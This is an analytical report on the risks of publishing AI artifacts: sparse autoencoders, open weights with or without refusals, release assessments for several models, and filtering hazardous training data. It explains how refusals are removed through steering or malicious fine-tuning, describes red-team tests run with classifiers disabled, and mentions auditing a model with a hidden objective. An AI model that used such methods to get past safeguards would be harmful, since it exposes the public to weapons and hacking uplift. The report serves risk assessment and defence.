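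Steering seems much better at changing a model's manner than at adding ability. The Qwen team tried to use it to generate correct answers for training, but steering alone could not produce them for problems that needed several precise steps. Making a model worse was easier, for example by causing it to repeat itself endlessly. Similarly, an attacker might use steering to change whether a model is willing to discuss virology, but is unlikely to teach it virology it never learned.

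### An SAE for a closed model

An SAE fits one layer of one model. Its encoder needs that layer's activity as input, and steering changes that activity as the model runs. A customer who uses a closed model through an API can neither read nor change the activity, because the API returns only text. Someone who obtained an SAE for Claude Mythos 5 but had only API access could not run the encoder on the model's activity or use the SAE to steer the model.

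Someone who obtained a closed model's SAE couldn't use it on an unrelated open-weight model, because each model's internal activity is arranged differently. Closely related models are a possible exception. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind made SAEs for its Gemma 3 chat models by fine-tuning the SAEs for the base models. If a company built a closed model from a public one, an SAE for the closed model might partly work on the public one.

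The SAE would still leak a few facts. W_e has one column for each number in x, so it reveals the width of the layer. A set that covers every layer also reveals how many layers there are. For a model of ordinary design, a rule of thumb turns these into an estimate of size:

> number of weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The 8-billion-weight Qwen model has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, for which the rule gives about 7.2 billion weights. But the rule fails for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Four of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* have the same width, 2,048, although they range from 1.7 billion to 35 billion weights. These numbers might interest a competitor, but they would not help anyone make a weapon.

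An SAE without labels reveals little about which concepts the model represents, because the recipient can't run text through the model to see what activates each feature. They could if the model's weights leaked, so a developer should not assume that a published SAE will always be useless.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published findings from SAEs on closed models without publishing the SAEs. In 2024 Anthropic described SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI described one with 16 million for GPT-4. Both showed examples of features and the text that activated them. Anthropic also briefly let the public chat with a version of Claude steered with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made it bring up the bridge constantly. OpenAI did release SAEs for GPT-2, whose weights were already public.

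Outsiders can study a closed model's activity if the developer gives them access. Under the assessment program that OpenAI announced in November 2026, researchers from Goodfire will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training. Goodfire can publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The program gives outside experts the access they need to use an SAE, without providing the public with an independent audit.

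### An SAE for an open-weight model

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can read and change its activity, so they can use an SAE for that model immediately. Several companies have released large sets. In 2025, Goodfire published SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. To make the set, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters, more than ten times the ten models' combined total. Alibaba released 14 groups of SAEs for seven models in May 2026.

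These releases can have looser or stricter terms than the models they were made for. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists Google's tools under a license that requires little more than credit, while the Gemma models come with Google's own terms of use. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a permissive license, but *Qwen-Scope* forbids people to use interpretability tools to generate harmful material or, except for scientific research, to interfere with a model's capabilities. Someone planning an attack would presumably ignore this restriction, and could use the model without the SAE anyway.

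Changing a model's internal activity can weaken its refusals, and an SAE is one way to look for what to change. One simpler way to find a direction for steering is to average the model's activity over texts that have some property and subtract its average over texts that don't. This needs labeled examples but no SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison in which researchers steered a Llama model to answer in a chosen language. The simple difference scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3. The two versions changed different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap, but this comparison shows no benefit from using one. An attacker with the weights can also remove refusals by fine-tuning, which lasts and doesn't require changing the activity at every token.

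The model's own neurons may be another substitute for SAEs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. The pairing seemed arbitrary, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that they share. If most neurons make sense in this way, researchers can study a network without first training an SAE.

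Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship program, found some support for this in open-weight models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. In *Part 2*, they report that using neurons to steer a model works about as well as using trained methods.

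*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse and predictable, but this is disputed. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model, and reports tests on 23. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so there would be far more neurons to examine.

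Attackers who have a model's weights also have its neurons, and can use them without waiting for this debate to end. Someone who wants a model to stop refusing already knows what behavior to look for, whereas SAEs are more useful for finding something nobody thought to look for, which is usually an auditor's problem. Like auditors, though, attackers may want to find hazardous knowledge that a developer tried to make a model forget. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that neurons helped show how, so withholding an SAE would not prevent this kind of search.

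### Feature labels without the SAE

A developer could publish its list of feature labels and keep the SAE private. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability data, has such a list for an open model on its *gemma-3-27b* page, and anyone can search it. One feature Google has shown from its Gemma tools responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

A feature's label alone does not let a reader change the model, and it is weak evidence about what the model can do. A model may have a feature that responds to any mention of a dangerous virus even if the model cannot explain how to grow the virus. A score on a virology test is much stronger evidence. A label that named an obscure technique could still draw attention to a dangerous idea, but a developer could avoid this by using a broader term.

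The passages published to support a label can be riskier than the label itself. For a feature that responds to methods of altering viruses, the passages that activate it most strongly could come from the papers a developer would filter out of its training data. Publishing them would give readers the results of a search for hazardous text. The developer could instead publish harmless passages for these features, or describe what the strongest examples have in common without showing them.

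The labels also give limited reassurance to outsiders, who can't check them without the model. A feature labeled "deception" might respond to lies, to stories about liars, or to something else that often appears with them.

### How much auditors gain

The best argument for SAEs is that they can help people discover behavior they did not know to test for. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, with SAEs among their methods. The fourth could use the model only through an API and failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors this kind of access to a model, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams had other advantages, such as the training data.

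SAEs can also help developers improve training data. The Qwen team looked for safety-related features that its existing examples rarely activated, and generated new examples to activate them. A model trained with 4,000 of these and 4,000 ordinary safety examples scored 77.8% on safety tests. A model trained with general synthetic safety data in place of the new examples scored 72.0%.

Comparisons with simpler methods have been more disappointing. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the training examples. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's internal activity, was almost perfect even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A detector that combined about 20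 features fit them, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Probes also performed worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The SAEs did reveal that harmful and harmless prompts in the data differed slightly in formatting, which a detector could exploit. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found this without SAEs, given more time. They decided to give basic SAE research lower priority, and later that year their group released Gemma Scope 2, mainly as a tool for others.

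Other studies cast doubt on the usual ways of judging SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an SAE at random values and trained only the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behavior. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs for models with random weights, which had learned nothing, often got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. A regulator should therefore not accept a high score or convincing labels as proof that a developer understands its model.

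These results suggest that the public benefit of today's SAEs is modest, and the case for publishing them depends largely on how little risk they add. The results do not rule out better SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also reports disappointing results but leaves open the possibility that a future version could be especially useful for monitoring and controlling models.

### Should interpretability research be public?

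AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about whether to publish interpretability findings at all. Those who favor caution worry less about misuse of a particular SAE than about general insights, because researchers who learn how a network solves problems may also learn how to build a more capable one. Some have proposed sharing the most important findings only among organizations that promise not to use them to make models more capable.

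Some evidence suggests that interpretability can have this effect. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University credits close study of attention, the mechanism by which models relate one token to another, with "numerous fundamental improvements". He offers this as a reason to value the field, but it is equally a reason for the cautious side to worry. The Qwen team used steering to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, so that a model would learn to avoid repeating itself. One model's score on a multilingual mathematics test rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of its other scores barely changed.

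Supporters of open publication reply that any successful AI research may make models more capable, and that interpretability is not especially likely to. They think researchers should withhold a result if it looks dangerous, whether or not it came from interpretability. They add that secrecy would slow progress in a field where much is still unknown. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), estimates that people currently understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings.

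The reply is more convincing for the work published so far. Most of it describes small or open models, and outside researchers have repeatedly corrected mistaken claims about what SAEs find, which they could not have done if the tools and results had been secret. But a developer should be as cautious with a finding that shows how to strengthen a model's reasoning about pathogens as with the part of a training recipe that most improves biology scores.

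## Model weights with and without safeguards

A reward model, classifier or sparse autoencoder is of little use to an attacker who has no model to use it with, but the weights are the model itself. Most developers hold several versions of the weights, which respond very differently to harmful requests.

| Version | Where it comes from | Usual response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pre-training alone | Unpredictable, because it continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions |
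| Safety-trained model | The developer trains the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones | Refuses |
| Helpful-only model | The developer trains the model to follow instructions without refusing | Complies |
| Stripped derivative | Somebody else removes the refusals from published safety-trained weights | Complies |

A developer decides who gets its helpful-only model, but it has no control over versions of its models from which others have removed the safeguards. Publishing a base model also gives people most of a helpful-only model, because a base model has never learned to refuse and training it to follow instructions is routine. This is easy to overlook because base models are awkward to use.

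Removing refusals makes a model more willing to help with harmful tasks without making it more capable. Someone can also train the model to be better at the dangerous task itself. Wallace and colleagues call both "malicious fine-tuning".

### Why refusals may not protect published weights

Many people who worry about open weights think that the safety training makes little difference to the risk. Their argument has four premises:

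1. The weights hold the dangerous capability, and safeguards only restrict access to it.
2. Anyone running the weights can switch off the filters around them.
3. Trained-in refusals cost far less to undo than the model cost to train.
4. One skilled person who undoes them can publish the result for everybody else.

If all four are true, publishing safeguarded weights amounts to publishing unsafeguarded ones.

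Dangerous capability mostly remains in a model's weights after safety training. In one test, Wallace and colleagues asked gpt-oss for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The safety-trained model scored zero because it refused. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Some of the gain was new, because the fine-tuning also taught the model to use a web browser better, but much of the knowledge must have been in the weights already. Some developers filter their training data to try to keep such knowledge out of the weights.

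Switching off a filter is easy for people who run the model themselves, but not for a hosting company's customers. Refusals take more effort to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and enough further training can undo any safeguard. Developers can at best make this harder. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of further training often defeat current defenses, and that tests can make these defenses look more durable than they are. Removing refusals needn't make a model worse at other things. OpenAI's modified copy of gpt-oss refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities.

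Some researchers are trying to make removing safeguards cost nearly as much as retraining the model. Success would make the third premise false, but nobody has achieved it robustly yet.

When one team removes a model's safeguards and republishes the weights, people who couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves can use the result. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI company. An ordinary user can't remove the safeguards from a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but can use a version that a professional team has modified and uploaded. So building refusals into published weights mainly delays misuse. The delay is probably shortest for the most capable models, because more people want them.

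Supporters of open release can reply that few people are able to run the largest models. Inkling, for example, has 975 billion weights and needs about 2 terabytes of graphics memory at full precision, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). That takes 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors or eight of the newer B300s. A compressed version needs half as many.

Few individuals could buy that hardware, but many could rent it. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, eight H200s would cost $32 an hour, or $768 a day. Modifying a model of this size takes engineering skill and more hardware than running it, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Their conclusion is convincing for removing a model's safeguards but less so for using the modified model afterwards, especially if a careless company hosts it. The hardware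 barrier will also fall as small models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might eventually become dangerous.

The argument therefore applies to anyone with some technical skill and a few thousand dollars. Refusals still stop casual users, particularly on hosted services. But even if the argument is entirely right, publishing weights is dangerous only if the model is dangerous without its safeguards. A developer can check this before release by removing the safeguards from a copy and testing it.

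### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Three developers have published assessments that they used to justify releasing weights.

| | gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Inkling (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | Beam (Reflection AI, November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested without refusals? | Yes, with extra training in biology and hacking | Yes, with a fine-tuning study | None reported |
| Compared with | o3 and open-weight models | Open-weight models | 12 open-weight models |
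| Trial with people | None reported | None reported | 20 novices |
| Conclusion | Small added capability in biology | No material added risk | "Limited" risk |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) discusses whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the level OpenAI calls High, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

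Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to simulate a well-funded attacker who could not train such a model from scratch. For biology, they combined web browsing with specialist data, some of it from public tests, including WMDP questions.

The fine-tuned model's results on four biology tests were as follows.

| Test | Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
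|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating a threat | Lower | Within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It stayed below o3 in hacking. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached without fine-tuning.

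The comparison with other open models was not quite fair, because OpenAI did not fine-tune them or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. The comparison therefore overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but in July 2025 it began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so gpt-oss was probably not far below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools simple, and that more sophisticated software for running the model might have raised its scores. Attackers can apply later improvements in training methods and tools to the same weights, so the worst-case estimate from August 2025 may now be too low.

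OpenAI described its method only in general terms, but in enough detail for other developers to run a similar test. It did not release the fine-tuned weights, which would have spared attackers the work of fine-tuning the model themselves.

### Inkling and the risk it added

Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company also considered whether Inkling might make harmful capability easier to use, since it accepts images and audio and is easy to customize. A model could increase risk in this way without being more capable than its rivals.

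The company tested the model on weapons and hacking, broader misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organizations early access. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, tried to get the model to help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The other two, Scale AI and Handshake AI, tested general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users.

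The model card is much less informative than OpenAI's paper. Thinking Machines Lab reports a score of 78.0% on FORTRESS, a test of how models handle adversarial requests, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. The 78.0% is for the version with its refusals intact, which a serious attacker would not use. The company says it also tested versions with the refusals suppressed, but the card gives no scores for them, nor any scores on weapons or hacking tests.

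Readers waited four months for some of the missing numbers, and they shouldn't have had to get them from a competitor. In November Reflection AI reported that Inkling scored 55.5% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, the second-highest of 13 open models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 56.4%, and its weights were already public when Inkling came out. The claim that Inkling added little seems correct, at least on this test.

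### How Beam could score highest and still be "Limited"

Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on a range of biology tests.

| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52.0% | Tied for 3rd | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
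| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 1st | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Designing DNA fragments | 82.1% | 11th | 100% (three models) |
| Evading DNA screening | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% (Kimi K3) |

A high score relative to other models is most worrying on the pathogen test, because that test covers practical work with pathogens that experts think could be used as weapons. Yet Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that Beam makes no material difference to that risk compared with similar open-weight models.

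Beam led by only one correct answer out of 300. Each model answered 100 questions three times. Beam got 183 answers right (61.0%), GLM-5.2 got 182, and three other models got 180. Chance could easily move any of these scores by five percentage points. Beam was near the bottom on the two tests that required it to carry out a task with tools, although it rose to fifth in evading screening when only the best of its three attempts counted.

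The rating is reasonable as a statement about marginal risk, because someone who already has GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would gain very little from Beam's knowledge of pathogens. But the rating is relative, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the whole group is. Every model scored at least 48.3% on the pathogen test. According to SecureBio, 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

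A more serious weakness is that Reflection AI reports no tests of Beam after malicious fine-tuning or with its refusals removed. Refusals probably made little difference to the knowledge tests. For example, Beam refused 4.9% of the advanced biology questions, and excluding those refusals raises its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. Nobody outside the company knows how much Beam would improve with extra training in biology.

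Reflection AI also gave twenty people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against 14 indicators of whether they would work in a laboratory. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been 1.1.

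Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support this conclusion because it had no group working without AI. It also had a severe floor effect, and one high score among ten people could reflect a rare but real danger. The trial's comparison of the two models may have measured refusals more than ability. On the BioTIER test, Beam refused 64.6% of the risky prompts, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%, so Beam might have done better with its safeguards removed. Reflection AI treats the trial as only one piece of evidence and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

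### Releasing weights without safeguards on purpose

Some people have legitimate reasons to want models that don't refuse requests. Security testers have to write working attacks to check their clients' defenses, and biologists run into refusals during ordinary research. Others object to what a developer has taught its model not to discuss. Wallace and colleagues list several public "uncensored" models, including a version of DeepSeek R1 that the search company Perplexity modified to remove Chinese political censorship.

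Red-teamers need a version of the model without refusals because they can't measure what a model can do when it refuses. They also need to know which safeguard stopped a request, in case that safeguard fails. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how useful this access can be. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of one unreleased model, and SecureBio asked each version to get DNA orders past suppliers' screening.

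| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| All production safeguards | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, original version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| "Railfree", with neither classifiers nor trained-in refusals | 0% |

The railfree version scored 69.8% on the task, so the model had the capability. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even with their classifiers off, but this model almost never did, so the classifiers were its only safeguard. SecureBio reported the problem four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied an updated version a week later, before the public release.

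SecureBio found the gap by comparing versions of the model, without OpenAI publishing any weights. Testing only the finished product or only the railfree version would have missed the problem, because the finished product would have refused every request and the railfree version was never supposed to refuse.

Restricted access limits outside testing and research. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to its final report, and scientists elsewhere can't repeat its tests on the railfree model. OpenAI also chose who got access. Some research, such as work on making safeguards harder to remove, requires changing the weights. Scientists can do much of this work on weaker open models, though Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek R1 was valuable to safety researchers because it was close to the frontier.

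If a developer has already published a model's safety-trained weights, also publishing a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, would make little difference to experts. Skilled attackers and researchers can already remove the refusals themselves. Publication would mostly save time for people who can't, and the researchers among them can apply for access, while attackers can't. If the developer has kept all its weights private, publishing the helpful-only version would release all the dangerous capabilities that the safeguards were meant to keep from users. There is little reason in either case to prefer unrestricted publication to vetted access.

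### Staged release and the three zones

Developers can open a model in steps and stop if they find a problem. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings because of its dual-use risks. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

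The early steps of a staged release give defenders a head start and let the developer see how people misuse the model while there is still time to respond. Thinking Machines also favors staging, with monitored APIs and hosted fine-tuning as intermediate steps, but notes that each expansion of access lets in more people who might misuse the model. Staging probably helps most against hacking, because partners can fix flaws before attackers have the weights.

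Releasing a model in stages doesn't by itself make the final release safer. In Reflection AI's tests, GLM-5.3 refused at most 35.9% of BioTIER's risky prompts, and anyone can now modify it. Z.AI's account also omits what the partners found and what finding would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the staging could have prevented the release or only delayed it.

Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones before release.

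| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Releases in stages, or restricts access to vetted users or an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological attack | Suspends or postpones release |

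A model qualifies for the green zone only if its worst likely derivative is acceptable, which applies the lesson of the gpt-oss assessment. The framework also treats open models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are and filter their requests.

Developers choose a zone by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, which leaves a lot of discretion to a company that wants to publish. The last factor is particularly hard to apply because it depends on the resilience of the society that receives the model, and published weights reach every country at once, including those with poor defenses.

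The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This would save small developers a lot of work, but it could become unsafe as the frontier advances. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that holds for hacking, open models would match Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, between October 2026 and April 2027. By then they might be well below the closed frontier but still as capable as a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell. Developers should base the checks on what a model can do, regardless of what its rivals can do.

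### The dispute over open weights at the frontier

Supporters of open release worry most about concentrated power. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, a few laboratories would hold most of the expertise in training and running AI, and everyone else would be less able to understand or govern it. Tse and colleagues add that open models let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines, let people adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, and let a security team use AI without depending on a foreign supplier.

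Most of these uses don't require dangerous capability. The hospital doesn't need a model that can troubleshoot work with pandemic viruses. Cybersecurity is the main exception, because defenders need a model that finds flaws as well as the attackers' model does. The case for opening the strongest models therefore depends heavily on whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that they would. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard every way in. Attackers can also tolerate many failures from unreliable AI tools, which defenders can't fully trust in important systems. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking AI favors offense, at least in the short term. The polling is weak evidence about the long run, when defenders may have used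 the same models to remove most of the easy flaws, but nobody can recall published weights if the short term goes badly.

The two sides also disagree about what a developer must show before publishing. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

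This is a problem for compromises such as the one proposed by Özcan and colleagues, who would open more capable models as developers demonstrate their safety. If Krueger is right and the standard for demonstrating safety is strict, no frontier model could meet it. The marginal-risk standard that Thinking Machines and Reflection AI used is much easier to meet, because a developer only has to show that comparable weights are already public. But it can't justify the first release at a new level of capability, and once one company makes that release anyway, the standard permits all the others to follow.

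## Weights trained without the dangerous material

Removing a model's refusals exposes only the capabilities it already has. If training never taught it how to work with dangerous viruses, it would comply with an attacker's request but give a useless answer. A developer might then be able to publish the weights safely, and researchers and businesses would keep nearly all the benefits.

This approach works only if hazardous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge, the developer removes enough of the hazardous knowledge, an attacker cannot cheaply add it back, and a model that reasons well cannot work it out from everything else it has learned. Many developers filter their training data, but in July 2026 Thinking Machines still called the approach "an active research question rather than an established solution".

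### Filtering, unlearning and tamper resistance

Data filtering happens before training, whereas unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge and tries to delete it. In one such method, *circuit breaking*, the developer trains the model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but it tends not to last. According to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a few hundred steps of further training can bring the capability back at negligible cost. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

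In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that it works badly. One well-known method often failed against real fine-tuning and made models less fluent. The paper *DETER* (November 2026) tries to combine this approach with filtering. Its method uses the hazardous documents during pre-training to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject, instead of discarding them.

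A developer can also try to confine the hazardous knowledge to a small group of weights during training and delete those weights before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

The most thorough test of filtering on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in whether their training data had been filtered.

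The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the study, puts the list at about 6,000 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest go to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

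The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% in a final, more specialized round. Using the classifier in the final round reduced the 9.4% to 5.0%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. They first had to repair it, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In one repaired version, where the models did not see the answer options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models also did worse than the unfiltered model on a multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking lowered scores there even further. Filtering did not noticeably harm general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

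The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers, for about 10,000 steps. Earlier defenses had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

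The defense failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about the findings of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when they could read the relevant abstract first. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, unless an attacker had also fine-tuned the model.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a task that draws on 50 papers, where much of the work is choosing and combining the relevant passages.

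The researchers also tried training models on false information about the hazardous subjects, hoping this would work even better than leaving the subjects out. It often raised the models' scores instead, possibly because the fake documents still taught them to recognize the right kind of answer.

The team deliberately kept these models weak, training them only until the unfiltered one got about half the original WMDP biology questions right. The study is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a small model, but even the unfiltered model was probably far from being able to help with a weapon.

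### Can hazardous knowledge be separated?

Biology and hacking seem to differ greatly here. One WMDP question is about which mutations researchers observed when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The answer is an experimental result reported in a limited number of papers, so a model trained without those papers will probably be unable to give it. The model can still be good at law, programming and most of medicine.

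Filtering never separates dangerous material perfectly from the rest of the training data. In *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, a newsletter about the two companies' joint research, AE Studio writes that "you can't teach a model biology without brushing up against virology". Hazardous passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards useful material. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford address this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) by filtering individual tokens.

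Hacking is harder to separate from general coding skill, because somebody who can read unfamiliar code, work out why it crashes and test a theory about the cause already has most of the skills needed to exploit a flaw. In October 2026 Moonshot provided a rare test of how much filtering helps. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its new model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

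Moonshot tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security material removed | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

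The unfiltered version improved on its predecessor by 57.2 percentage points, and the filtered version by 47.7. Removing the security material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. It doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but that would make little difference to an attacker who can try many targets.

The obvious explanation for the remaining improvement is general skill at programming and solving problems, but the experiment can't prove it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering began only after K3's pre-training, and anything K3 had learned about security was still in the weights. The filter may also have missed some material.

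K3 may show what happens when a model's training data contains little about exploits. It was much weaker at hacking than its general abilities would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a speculative explanation based on a US official's accusation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about exploits. If this is right, K3's training data was accidentally filtered, which limited its hacking ability for a while. But after more training on general tasks, its successor solved 81% of the exploit problems.

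Casper and colleagues consider it unresolved whether filtering can limit a skill like hacking, which is closely tied to its beneficial uses. They think filtering works best on entire fields of science or engineering. It has worked less well on niche topics within a field, and on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from very few examples.

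### Do filters catch enough?

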